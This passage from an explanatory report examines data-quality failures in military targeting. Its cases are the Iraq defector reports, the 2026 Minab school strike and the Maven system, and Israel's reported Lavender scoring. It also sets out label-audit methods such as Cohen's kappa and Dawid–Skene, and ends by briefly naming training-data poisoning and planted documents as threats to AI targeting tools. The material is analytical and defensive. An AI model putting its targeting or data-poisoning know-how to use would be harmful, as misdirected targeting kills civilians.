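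The source was a defector. The Iraqi National Congress, an exile group opposed to Saddam Hussein, had brought him to the Pentagon's attention. He told the Defense HUMINT Service, which collected intelligence from human sources for the Pentagon, that Iraq had decided in 1996 to set up mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The CIA and a foreign intelligence service soon judged that he was making things up. In May 2002 the Defense HUMINT Service issued a fabrication notice, a formal warning that a source has invented his information.

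But the service did not recall the report, and an analyst searching for mobile laboratories could find it without seeing the notice. Analysts began using the report again in July, and it contributed to the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, the joint assessment that Congress received before voting on the war.

Another informant reported in 2001 that Iraq had transportable production facilities. He retracted this in October 2003, but the Commission found that the service had neither recalled nor corrected his report.

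Recalling the defector's report would probably not have changed the overall assessment, because most of the information came from a third man, code-named Curveball, whose reports the CIA recalled only in 2004. But a recall in 2002 would have removed one of the sources that appeared to confirm Curveball's account.

### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. But officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told Bloomberg that two American Tomahawk missiles hit the school and that some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's reporting,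 gives the fullest account of what they said.

The underlying fault was an outdated record. The building had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base, so its military classification appears to have been correct when an analyst first entered it. The officials blamed the old data and how staff handled it, not a tip from an informant with a stake in the strike.

#### The building and its record

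Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in one compound, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). By 2016 a fence separated them. The New York Times (2026) found that watchtowers near the building were gone, three public entrances had opened, a sports field had been painted on the asphalt, and the walls had been painted blue and pink. Online maps labelled the school, and it had a website about its students and teachers, the Daily Herald reported.

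The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which maintains the American database of potential targets, still classified the building as military. People briefed on the preliminary inquiry told The New York Times that the agency's "target coding" had this label when it reached US Central Command, which was running the war.

Early accounts of the classification conflicted. One person told the Washington Post that the list identified the building as a factory, and another mentioned an arms depot in the same area that planners might have confused with the school, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). If planners did confuse the two buildings, a newer record of the school might not have prevented the strike. Two sources told Reuters (2026) that out-of-date intelligence appeared to be the cause, and officials who later described the full investigation also said that the building's classification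 as a Revolutionary Guard facility had not been corrected.

#### The analyst's note

An intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the database planners used to develop targets, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises an earlier Los Angeles Times report.

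The Decoder also repeats a New York Times finding that the imagery used was seven years old. That would date it to about 2019, at least two years after the dividing walls went up. If the figure is right, the images on file could already have shown a separate building with a playground, and the outdated part was the classification. The last observation that correctly supported that classification must have been ten to thirteen years old. At the illustrative rate of 2% a year, a record of that age would be wrong about 18% to 23% of the time.

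A provenance record would have helped. The date of observation would have shown that the classification was older than the images, and the analyst's note would have appeared on the target's entry as an unresolved objection. But someone would still have had to read the objection and act on it.

#### MIDB and MARS

The main American target database is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in updates. Its planned replacement, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), is supposed to automate much of this work but is years behind schedule. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies. When Bloomberg asked about the flaws and the delay, a Defense Intelligence Agency spokesperson said the assigned analysts' work was thorough.

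Problems with target data had appeared before Minab. The Decoder reports that target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old, and that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one. In Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, a former senior defence official says that specialists may designate a building as a target years in advance, with several layers of oversight, but that nobody necessarily looks at it again until commanders consider a strike.

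MARS could make updating faster, but automation alone would not have delivered the 2019 note. Developers would also have had to connect the analyst's tool, and someone would have needed the authority to change the classification based on the note.

#### Warnings and the final review

The platform that staff used to develop targets contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence. Three anonymous sources told CNN that senior commanders had bypassed these warnings for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the school strike. Central Command did not respond when The New Arab asked about the claim. If the claim is true, the military had a warning that the data was old, and its commanders decided to go ahead anyway.

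Staff had little time for checks. Diplomatic talks collapsed shortly before the operation, so staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days, according to The New Indian Express. Officials told Bloomberg that preparing lists of proposed targets took several minutes with the Maven Smart System, compared with hours in earlier conflicts. American forces then hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

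According to former military officials cited in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), people would normally review the targets again in the last day or two before a strike. If they noticed an anomaly, they could ask for software to compare old and new images pixel by pixel. It is unclear whether anyone did, or whether Central Command requested target vetting, which is optional under American doctrine. One former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting for the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

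Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not review the site either. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's own team had reportedly gone from ten to one. Officials told Bloomberg that the review did not happen partly because of these cuts and partly because of a decision not to involve the group in planning. Such reviews were routine but not mandatory. They include mapping the civilians and civilian buildings around a target, which might have revealed the school, though the officials could not say whether that would have been enough.

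#### Expectations of Maven and the question of blame

The officials said some Central Command personnel expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence behind a target. The officials did not know why the personnel expected this, but considered overreliance on AI one of the causes of the strike.

Palantir denies that its software was at fault. A spokesperson said the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data, but added that users of such tools often come to understand them differently from how the contract describes them.

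Albergotti's sources blamed people, particularly those who gather intelligence and analyse satellite images to build target lists. In March, he argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because a closer look at the imagery or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. Reuters had found it in Iranian business listings. Software could have found the school if someone had set it to check, but that does not rebut the later finding that staff wrongly believed Maven was already checking.

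The two explanations are compatible. People left the classification uncorrected, and some of them then relied on a check that the software's maker says it never promised. The published accounts do not establish that Maven chose the school. Staff entered the site into the system with other potential targets, and it was among those recommended for the first day. Later reviewers started from the same classification, so their agreement added little evidence that it was right.

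Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a neglected career and said that as early as 2017 he could hardly find people to fill posts. Better software alone would not have supplied the analysts needed to follow up its warnings.

#### The death toll

Bloomberg counted more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults, according to Cohen in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Michigan Public (2026) gave a figure of at least 165 civilians alongside an American official's account, and Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva spoke of 150 students.

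Mehr News' *اعتراف آمریکاییها به قتلعام کودکان میناب* reports that Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, cited at least 156 civilian deaths when he brought articles of impeachment against Hegseth. His list includes 120 pupils, 26 teachers and seven parents who were trying to get their children out. It also includes a teacher's unborn child, without whom the total would be below 156. Differences in whom people count therefore explain some of the gap between the tolls, but not the gap between 120 and 168 children.

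#### The unreleased investigation

Within a week of the strike, staff had completed the first two stages of the standard damage assessment, which indicated that the United States had hit the school. DIA analysts usually examine all the relevant imagery and intelligence in a third stage. Cohen's sources said nobody had ordered the third stage by early July. A US official replied that the Pentagon's separate investigation was meant to replace it.

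That investigation began in March, and its findings went to Central Command in April. One of Cohen's sources said the command had "locked down" the investigation, and sources said only a handful of officers could see what the interviews had revealed. That information could have helped commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran. If the sources are right, secrecy blocked a correction that should have reached everyone using similar records.

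Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, told Congress in May that the investigation into the Iran school strike was "coming to an end". The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that in October, Pentagon officials planned to hold the report at least until after the elections. A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft also seeks its release. Mehr News reported in November that the Pentagon still described the investigation as under way. News outlets had reported no release by early December 2026.

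Most of what the public knows about the failures therefore comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may want to shift blame to another office or to the software. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reported that a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The mission said the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target and that this "went beyond negligence". Human Rights Watch (2026) also said the military had clearly not taken all feasible precautions.

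### Automated cross-checks

An automated cross-check compares a target's record with other data and alerts a person when the two conflict. For Minab, comparing the military classification with an online map might have been enough to trigger an alert.

Palantir had demonstrated such a check before the strike. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes software that searches the area around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and homes. The user decides how far to search, which data to include and how often to repeat the check. The data always include the No Strike List, an official list of protected civilian sites, but that list can be out of date too. It is unclear whether staff ran this check on the school.

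After Minab, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the Maven system, according to *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command also uses more public information and has tightened its rules for refreshing planned targets. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new checks had already caught some anomalies, but did not say how many they had missed or how many false alarms they had raised.

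#### False alarms

In the invented list of 1,000 targets, 130 have changed use. If a check flags 80% of the changed sites and 10% of the others, it produces 104 correct alarms and 87 false ones, and it misses 26 changed sites. At half an hour each, reviewing the alarms takes about 96 hours, or one working day for 12 analysts. The review is worth that time if it keeps even one school off the list.

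If staff already keep the list up to date, most of the alarms will be false. With only 10 changed sites in 1,000, the same check gives 8 correct alarms and 99 false ones. Analysts who find that about nine alarms in ten are false may start to dismiss them all. An alert based only on a record's age has a similar weakness, because it may appear on most of the list and not show analysts where to look first. An alert that a public map shows a school at the target's coordinates gives the analyst something specific to check.

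#### Shared bad data

A cross-check cannot reveal an error that also appears in the comparison data. Suppose half of the 130 changed sites are wrong in both databases, perhaps because someone copied one into the other. The check can then catch at most 65, and at an 80% detection rate it catches 52 and misses 78. The comparison data need provenance records too, so staff can see whether the two databases come from separate observations.

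Public data are more likely to be independent of a military database, but they favour places whose occupants want to be found. The Minab school was an easy case because it had a website, but a family sheltering in a disused barracks won't have one, so the absence of a public listing is poor evidence that a building is military. Someone could also add a false school to an online map to protect a real arms depot, which is one reason to send the alarm to an analyst instead of removing the target automatically.

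#### Evidence from other fields

Research outside the military offers limited support for automated checks. *From Data Quality to Data Trustworthiness in AI-Driven Software-Intensive Embedded Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reviewed 27 studies of AI in settings such as vehicles and industrial equipment. Nine dealt with tracing data to its origin and five with its age, but none covered the whole process from collecting data to using a model.

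One of the reviewed systems lowers a record's trust score if the record fails a check against other systems, before the AI uses it. Nobody had validated the scoring formula end to end. In another experiment, researchers added noise to the data, and a score based on data quality fell as prediction errors rose, with a correlation of −0.95. Random noise is easier to detect than an outdated record that looks neat and complete, such as an entry for a building that has since become a school.

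A targeting officer also could not tell from a lower trust score what was wrong. A note such as "Public map shows a school here" would be more useful than a drop from 0.9 to 0.7, and it would belong in the field for unresolved objections.

#### Getting the correction back into the database

Maven still cannot correct the military's official intelligence databases by itself. The limit is sensible because a false alarm could otherwise erase a correct entry. But an analyst who confirms an anomaly in Maven also has to get the official record changed. If nobody does, the correction stays in Maven while planners elsewhere keep using the old classification, much as they did after the analyst's note in 2019.

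An army can test for this using sites it has already confirmed have changed use. Testers would put the old entries back into a copy of the database and count how many the cross-check flags. For each confirmed alarm, they would then track whether the correction reaches the official record, the target lists and any briefing that used the old entry, and how many days it takes.

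## Checking the labels used to train a targeting model

In the farmhouse case, the labellers who classed covered pickups as military trucks may all have been following the same instructions. If so, their labels would have agreed perfectly, and comparing them would not have revealed the mistake. An audit of training labels therefore has to check the definition of each category before it counts labelling errors.

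### Defining the category

A labelling guide tells labellers what belongs in each category. The table applies two possible definitions of "fighter" to the same invented people.

| Person | "Linked to the armed group" | "Current member of its armed wing" |
|---|---|---|
| A man who trains with an armed unit every week | Yes | Yes |
| A civil defence worker whom the group's government pays | Yes | No |
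| A man who left the armed wing three years ago | Yes | No |
| A fighter's brother who uses the fighter's old phone | Perhaps | No |

Careful labellers could apply either definition consistently, but a model trained on the first would learn to find rescue workers as well as fighters.

Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, separates the legal decision about which groups of people an army may attack from the decision about who belongs to those groups. He also distinguishes the features that make someone a lawful target from proxy features, which only tend to accompany them. Transporting munitions for an armed group could make someone a lawful target, while frequently changing phones is at most a proxy. A labelling guide should define "fighter" by the legal features. If labellers use proxies instead, a model trained on their labels will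 reproduce their guesses about who is a fighter.

Political definitions can also widen a category. Human Rights Watch (2024) points out that the Israeli military has banned Palestinian human rights organisations in the West Bank as "terrorist groups". It warns that a targeting tool trained using similarly broad definitions would be more likely to select civilians.

The guide should also state what evidence a label needs and how recent that evidence must be. It should let labellers answer "unclear". Developers can leave unclear cases out of the training data, but they should keep some in the tests because such cases will occur in use.

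### The dispute over Lavender

The best-known dispute over such a definition concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation published with the Israeli outlet Local Call, relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. The Israeli military disputes much of their account. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the systems.

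#### Who counted as an operative

According to the officers, developers gave Lavender data about known operatives of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The system then looked for people with similar characteristics among most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a similar machine. The features the book suggests include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house frequently. Civilians fleeing a war also change phones and addresses, so these features may distinguish militants less well in wartime.

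One source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. He said the team "used the term 'Hamas operative' loosely" and included civil defence workers in the data. In his view, training on their communication patterns made the system more likely to select civilians. This is one person's account, and he did not say how many such workers the data included.

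In a 2023 presentation, a Unit 8200 officer described a tool for "finding new terrorists" that used positive-unlabelled learning. Human Rights Watch believes this was either Lavender or a tool based on the same technology. In positive-unlabelled learning, developers label some known members of a category and leave everyone else unlabelled. This leaves no "civilian" labels to audit, and the result depends heavily on whom the developers chose as known members.

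It also depends on how typical the labelled members are. Suppose the army has labelled one fighter in five, chosen at random. A person with any given set of features is then five times as likely to be a fighter as to be a labelled fighter, and developers can correct for this. But a senior officer told +972 that before the war Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives. If the labelled fighters were mostly senior, no single correction would work for the junior fighters the army wanted to find.

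In the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, Emelie Andersin instead describes Lavender as a system trained by supervised learning on labelled data. She likewise says that overly broad or ambiguous label categories produce systematically flawed results.

#### The movable threshold

A score becomes a recommendation only when someone sets a threshold. One officer told +972 that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that commanders constantly demanded more targets. He said the system marked 37,000 people at its peak, but that the number kept changing with the threshold. He also said that when the army defined an operative more broadly, the system marked civil defence workers and police officers.

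Lowering the threshold means the system also flags people who resemble the labelled operatives less closely. Adding civil defence workers to the training data instead changes which kinds of people score highly. Raising the threshold would not undo that, because a civil defence worker might closely resemble the people in the training data and still score above it.

#### What the 10% measures

The officers said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. The staff judged 90% of the results accurate, and the army then approved general use of the system's lists. The reported 10% error is therefore a share of the people marked, which would be 3,700 of the 37,000.

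If the figure were a share of all non-fighters, a tenth of a million non-fighters would be 100,000 people, more than the total Lavender reportedly marked. Wolf's article mixes the two measures. It defines the "rate of false positives" as a share of people who are not targets, but some of its examples use the term for a share of those marked.

The invented figures below describe one system at three thresholds, in a population of 30,000 fighters and 1 million other people.

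| Threshold | Fighters marked | Others marked | Share of those marked who are not fighters | Share of non-fighters marked | Share of fighters missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 15,000 | 500 | 3% | 0.05% | 50% |
| 80 | 24,000 | 2,700 | 10% | 0.27% | 20% |
| 70 | 27,000 | 13,500 | 33% | 1.35% | 10% |

At a threshold of 80, the developers could truthfully report either that the list has a 10% error rate or that it leaves out 99.7% of non-fighters. A sample check is valid only for the threshold used to draw the sample, so if officers then lower the threshold to 70 and keep quoting 10%, they understate the share of mistakes by more than two thirds.

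The sample was also small. If it contained 300 people and 30 were errors, the true share of errors could plausibly be from 7% to 14%, or about 2,600 to 5,200 of the 37,000.

It is also unclear what the checkers counted as an error. +972 first describes the 90% as accuracy in identifying "affiliation with Hamas", but later says the other 10% were not members of its military wing. Suppose the checkers approved 270 of 300 people as affiliated with Hamas, and 45 of those worked only for its civilian government. If only members of the military wing counted as correct, the total would fall to 225, and the error rate would be 25% rather than 10%.

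One officer said the most common mistake happened when an operative had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger. Perfect labels would not have prevented this, because the description of the operative was right but led to whoever now had the phone.

#### The reported review and the army's reply

The officers said that the only check before approving a suspected junior militant as a target was whether the person was male, since the armed groups had no women in their ranks. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. This check would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man, such as a civil defence worker.

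The Israeli military rejected this account. In a statement The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it said it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must independently verify each target.

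That denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture, reported by +972, in which the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described ranking people by how similar they were to known militants. The lecture may have described a different tool, or practice may have changed.

The military has since published a longer account, IDF (2024), last updated in October 2026. It says that an authorised officer must approve any target an analyst identifies, and that being in the database is not enough to make someone a target. It also says that the military's tools rely on intelligence that analysts have already "gathered, assessed, and categorized", so even in the military's version, the results depend on categories that people assigned. The account gives the legal definition of a target, but it does not say how analysts define those categories or how often they get them wrong.

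### Image labels for the US military

The US military buys many of its image labels from a contractor. In September 2024 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, asked for bids for Sequoia, a programme that NGA (2024) described as the agency's largest data-labelling effort so far. A year later the agency chose Enabled Intelligence, a five-year-old AI company, for a seven-year contract worth up to $708 million, according to Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract* (2025).

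The labels are used to train vision models to tell objects apart and find targets of interest in imagery, as Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA’s $708 million AI training contract* explains. The labelling work also covers NGA's part of Maven, according to GovCon Wire's *NGA Selects Enabled Intelligence to Provide AI/ML Data Labeling Service*. A consistent labelling mistake could therefore affect several military programmes.

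A limited search found no public description of Sequoia's quality checks, such as how many images get a second label or what error rate the agency accepts. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by people who worked in the Pentagon's AI office, says that vetting data is especially important in targeting because systematic errors could have serious consequences. The framework asks developers to support claims about a system with evidence, including records of where the training data came from, but lets them choose how to assess risk.

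The agency could make a labelling contract more specific, for example by requiring a second, independent label on 5% of images. If second labels cost as much as first ones, this would cost about $5 million a year at the Sequoia contract's maximum value.

### Blind double labelling and chance agreement

In blind double labelling, two people label the same image and neither sees the other's answer. The second labeller should also not see the file name, the model's prediction or the database entry for the site, because any of these could suggest the answer. When the two disagree, a specialist decides using better evidence, such as a sharper image.

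The percentage of images on which two labellers agree can be misleading. Suppose each labeller marks 50 of 1,000 images as "military vehicle". Both mark 30 of the same images and both leave 930 unmarked, so they agree on 96% of the images. But if each had picked 50 images at random, they would have agreed on about 90.5% (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05).

Cohen's kappa, a measure that the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

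kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Here kappa is (0.96 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about 0.58. It is well below 1 because the labellers agreed on only 30 of the 70 images in which either of them saw a military vehicle.

Kappa also depends on how common each category is. If each labeller had put half the images in each category, the same 96% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.92. An auditor should therefore report the counts too, so readers can see which category caused the disagreements.

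A high kappa shows only that the labellers agree with each other. If both follow a guide that lists covered pickups as military, they can reach a kappa of 1 and still mislabel every covered civilian pickup.

### Estimating each labeller's errors

When three or more people label the same images, an auditor can estimate how often each person is wrong without knowing the right answers. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), the standard method comes from a 1979 paper by A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene, who wanted to estimate patients' true responses from recorded answers.

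The Dawid–Skene method describes each labeller's error rates in a table called a confusion matrix. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains that the table holds the probability of each answer for each true category. With two categories, the whole table can be worked out from the share of military vehicles that the labeller marks as military and the share of civilian vehicles that she marks as military. These correspond to the two rates that the army needs for an informant.

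The method alternates between two calculations, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out as formulas. One estimates the labellers' error rates from the current best guess about each image. The other uses those error rates to improve the guess:

P(category, given the labels) is proportional to P(category) × P(first label, given the category) × P(second label, given the category), and so on for every labeller.

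#### One round with three labellers

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal each label the same 100 images as military (M) or civilian (C). The table shows every combination of answers and the result after one round.

| Ana | Ben | Cal | Images | Majority vote | Chance of a military vehicle after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | M | M | 19 | Military | 99% |
| M | M | C | 9 | Military | 88% |
| M | C | M | 9 | Military | 88% |
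| C | M | M | 6 | Military | 62% |
| M | C | C | 5 | Civilian | 34% |
| C | M | C | 12 | Civilian | 10% |
| C | C | M | 12 | Civilian | 10% |
| C | C | C | 28 | Civilian | 1% |

1. The auditor starts by treating the majority vote as correct. This gives 43 military images and 57 civilian ones.
2. She then compares each labeller with the majority. Ana marked 37 of the 43 military images as military (86%) and 5 of the 57 civilian ones (9%). Ben and Cal each marked 34 of the 43 (79%) and 12 of the 57 (21%).
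3. She uses those rates to recalculate the probability for each image.

Ben and Cal called six images military that Ana called civilian. For each image, the starting odds that the vehicle is military are 43 to 57, or 0.754. Ana's answer has a likelihood ratio of 0.153, because she calls 14% of military images and 91% of civilian images civilian. Ben's and Cal's answers each have a likelihood ratio of about 3.76. Multiplying 0.754 × 0.153 × 3.76 × 3.76 gives odds of 1.63, or a 62% chance that the vehicle is military.

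The majority vote had treated these six images as certainly military. In the next round, the auditor recalculates the error rates using the new probabilities, and the chance that each image is military falls to 52%. After one more round it falls to 48%, so the six images move to the civilian category even though two of the three labellers called them military. Ana's answers count for more because her colleagues agree with her more often than they agree with each other.

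#### Choosing how much detail to estimate

The full method needs a lot of data. With ten types of vehicle, it must estimate 90 error rates for each labeller, because each type can be mistaken for nine others. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) says that this version often overfits small datasets, treating chance errors as real habits. A simpler version gives each labeller one accuracy rate for all categories, but it would hide a labeller's habit of calling civilian trucks military.

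Some images are also harder than others. A related method, GLAD, sets the chance of a correct label at 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*ab*)), where *a* is the labeller's ability and *b* is how easy the image is. A labeller with an ability of 2 would be right about 95% of the time on a clear image with *b* = 1.5, but only about 60% on a blurred one with *b* = 0.2. Without this adjustment, a good labeller who is assigned most of the blurred images could look careless.

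### Applying the method to informants

An army could use the Dawid–Skene method to estimate informants' error rates if several informants reported on the same people. It would have to ask each informant about everyone on a list, because an informant who has never mentioned someone may not know that person. The list should include people whom nobody suspects, because otherwise the army would learn little about false accusations.

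The method assumes that labellers make mistakes independently, given the true category. Informants who share a grudge or a rumour break this assumption.

Suppose two cousins and an outsider are each asked which of 100 men are fighters. All three name the same ten fighters. The cousins also name ten innocent men from a rival family, and nobody names the other 80, so the majority vote labels 20 men as fighters. Judged against that vote, the cousins appear to have made no mistakes, and the outsider appears to have missed half the fighters. Recalculating the labels with these error rates gives the same 20 names, so repeating the process changes nothing.

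The answers fit equally well whether the outsider missed ten fighters or the cousins made the same ten false accusations. No calculation using only these answers can show which happened. The army needs evidence from outside the group about some of the ten disputed men, such as observations by people who have not heard the cousins' story.

In experiments with image and text labellers, *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations Across Simple, Complex, and Multi-Object Annotation* (2023) also found that methods that give more weight to labellers who agree with the others gave poor results when a high proportion of labellers were inaccurate. This happened even in tasks with many possible answers, where one might expect inaccurate labellers to disagree with one another.

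Adding AI labellers may not solve the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) notes that language models used as judges share training data and model families, so their errors are not independent. *JABER* (2026) cites studies that found these errors to be substantially correlated. If five models all mistake covered pickups for military trucks, their agreement might provide little more evidence than one model's label.

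Newer methods are designed to account for these links. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) estimates which pairs of judges tend to agree and gives repeated agreement less weight. *JABER* jointly estimates whether a label is correct and whether the judges share a lasting bias. These methods could stop an auditor from counting the cousins as two independent sources, but she would still need outside evidence to find out whether they were right.

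### How many labels to check

An auditor can estimate the error rate of a large set of labels by checking a random sample against better evidence. If she finds 12 errors in 100 labels, the best estimate is 12%, but a standard 95% interval runs from about 7% to 20%. In a set of 100,000 labels, that means between about 7,000 and 20,000 errors. Narrowing the interval to about two percentage points on either side of the estimate would take roughly 1,000 checks.

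If a random sample of 300 labels contains no errors, this suggests an error rate of at most about 1% in the full set. If 1% of the labels were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A set of 100,000 labels could therefore still contain 1,000 wrong ones.

The auditor should sample the rarer category separately. If 5% of the labels are "military vehicle", a random sample of 300 will include only about 15 of them. Even if the auditor finds no mistakes among those 15, the error rate could still be as high as 18% for the labels that matter most to targeting. The auditor could instead check 300 "military vehicle" labels and 300 others.

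The auditor also makes mistakes. If she notices only 80% of errors and found 12, there were probably about 15. An auditor who uses the same faulty guide as the labellers will miss the errors it causes. At least some checks should use independent evidence, such as a photograph from the ground that shows what was under the pickup's cover. A label copied from a strike assessment is not enough, because the assessor may have copied it from the target file.

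An audit result also goes out of date. A new contractor, a revised labeling guide or images from another region can introduce new mistakes, so auditors should check a new sample of labels after any of these changes.

### Random and systematic errors

The same number of label errors can do very different amounts of damage. Suppose labellers accidentally swap "military" and "civilian" on 10% of images, regardless of what the images show. If one kind of vehicle is military 90% of the time, labellers will call it military 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If another kind is military 10% of the time, they will call it military 18% of the time. A model can still learn which kind is usually military, but it will need more images than it would with correct labels, and its probabilities will be wrong.

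Random labeling errors do more harm when the category is rare, because mislabeled items from the common category can outnumber correctly labeled items from the rare one. If 20 of 1,000 vehicles were military and 10% of the labels in each group were reversed, 98 civilian vehicles and 18 military ones would be labeled "military", so about 84% of those labels would be wrong. A model trained on them might still rank military vehicles above civilian ones, but an officer could not read its score as the chance that a vehicle is military.

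Labelling errors in one direction change which vehicles a model marks. If labellers call 20% of civilian vehicles military but never make the opposite mistake, vehicles with a 37.5% chance of being military get a "military" label half the time (0.375 + 0.2 × 0.625). A model trained on these labels that marks any vehicle it scores above 50% would mark some vehicles that are probably civilian.

A systematic error about one kind of item can do serious damage even when the overall error rate is low. Suppose civilian covered pickups make up 3% of the images and labellers call all of them military. The overall error rate is only 3%, but the model learns to mark every such pickup as military. Adding more images labelled the same way would reinforce the mistake. Auditors should therefore sort the errors they find by vehicle type, place, labeller and instruction, and look for clusters. Random checks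 may miss false labels planted on a handful of images, so deliberate mislabelling needs other tests.

A model can also learn something false from correct labels. In Wolf's example, most targets in the training data belong to one ethnic group and the civilians to another. The model may treat ethnicity as a sign of being a target, and then wrongly mark civilians as targets in a place where they belong to the first group. Viveros Álvarez, a member of a UN advisory body on AI, warns that biased data could lead a system to treat all civilian men as combatants.

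#### When the test contains the same mistake

Developers usually test a model on labelled images that they kept out of training. If the same people labelled both sets, the test will count the model as correct when it repeats their mistakes.

Suppose a test has 1,000 images, including 30 of civilian covered pickups that labellers called military. One model has learned this mistake and marks all 30 as military, while another, trained on corrected labels, marks them as civilian. Each model also makes 30 errors on the other images.

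| Model | Score on the faulty test | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the faulty labels | 97% | 94% |
| Trained on the corrected labels | 94% | 97% |

The developers would choose the worse model. A larger test with the same labels would make them more confident in that choice.

A separate team should label the test images using its own guide and better evidence, without seeing the training labels. Otherwise a high score may only mean that the model reproduces the judgments of the people who labelled its training data. The test set should include many cases that are easy to confuse, such as covered pickups, with results reported separately for each type. For a system that classifies people, it should include civil defence workers, police officers and former members of armed groups whose status investigators have established independently.

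## Screening for planted reports and poisoned data

Someone who wants to deceive a targeting system can send it a false tip, corrupt the data used to train a model, or plant a document in a source that a language model searches. A false tip misleads people about one person or place. Corrupted training data can distort many later answers, and its effect may last until developers retrain the model. A planted document has no effect until a search finds it. Because deceivers can adapt, an army should consider what would still get past each check if they knew how it worked.

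### Ukraine's eVorog service

Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation launched the eVorog ("e-Enemy") chatbot in March 2022, a few weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion. It lets citizens report Russian forces through the messaging app Telegram. A launch notice carried by Interfax-Ukraine sets out the steps:

1. The user confirms her identity through Diia, the government's app for identity documents and public services.
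2. She chooses whether she saw troops or equipment.
3. She sends a photo or video.
4. She gives the location.
5. She describes what she saw in her own words.

The chatbot also asks the person reporting when she saw what she is reporting and whether she is the primary source (Druziuk, *A Citizen-like chatbot allows Ukrainians to report to the government*). The phone's satellite navigation confirms the location, according to The Economist's *How a chatbot has turned Ukrainian civilians into digital resistance fighters* (2023).

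The identity check was a response to false reports. Slava Banik, an official at the ministry, told Druziuk that Russian bots had often flooded an earlier version with disinformation and that verifying reports had taken a long time. AppleInsider reported that the minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said the login was necessary "so that saboteurs cannot spam fake photos or videos".

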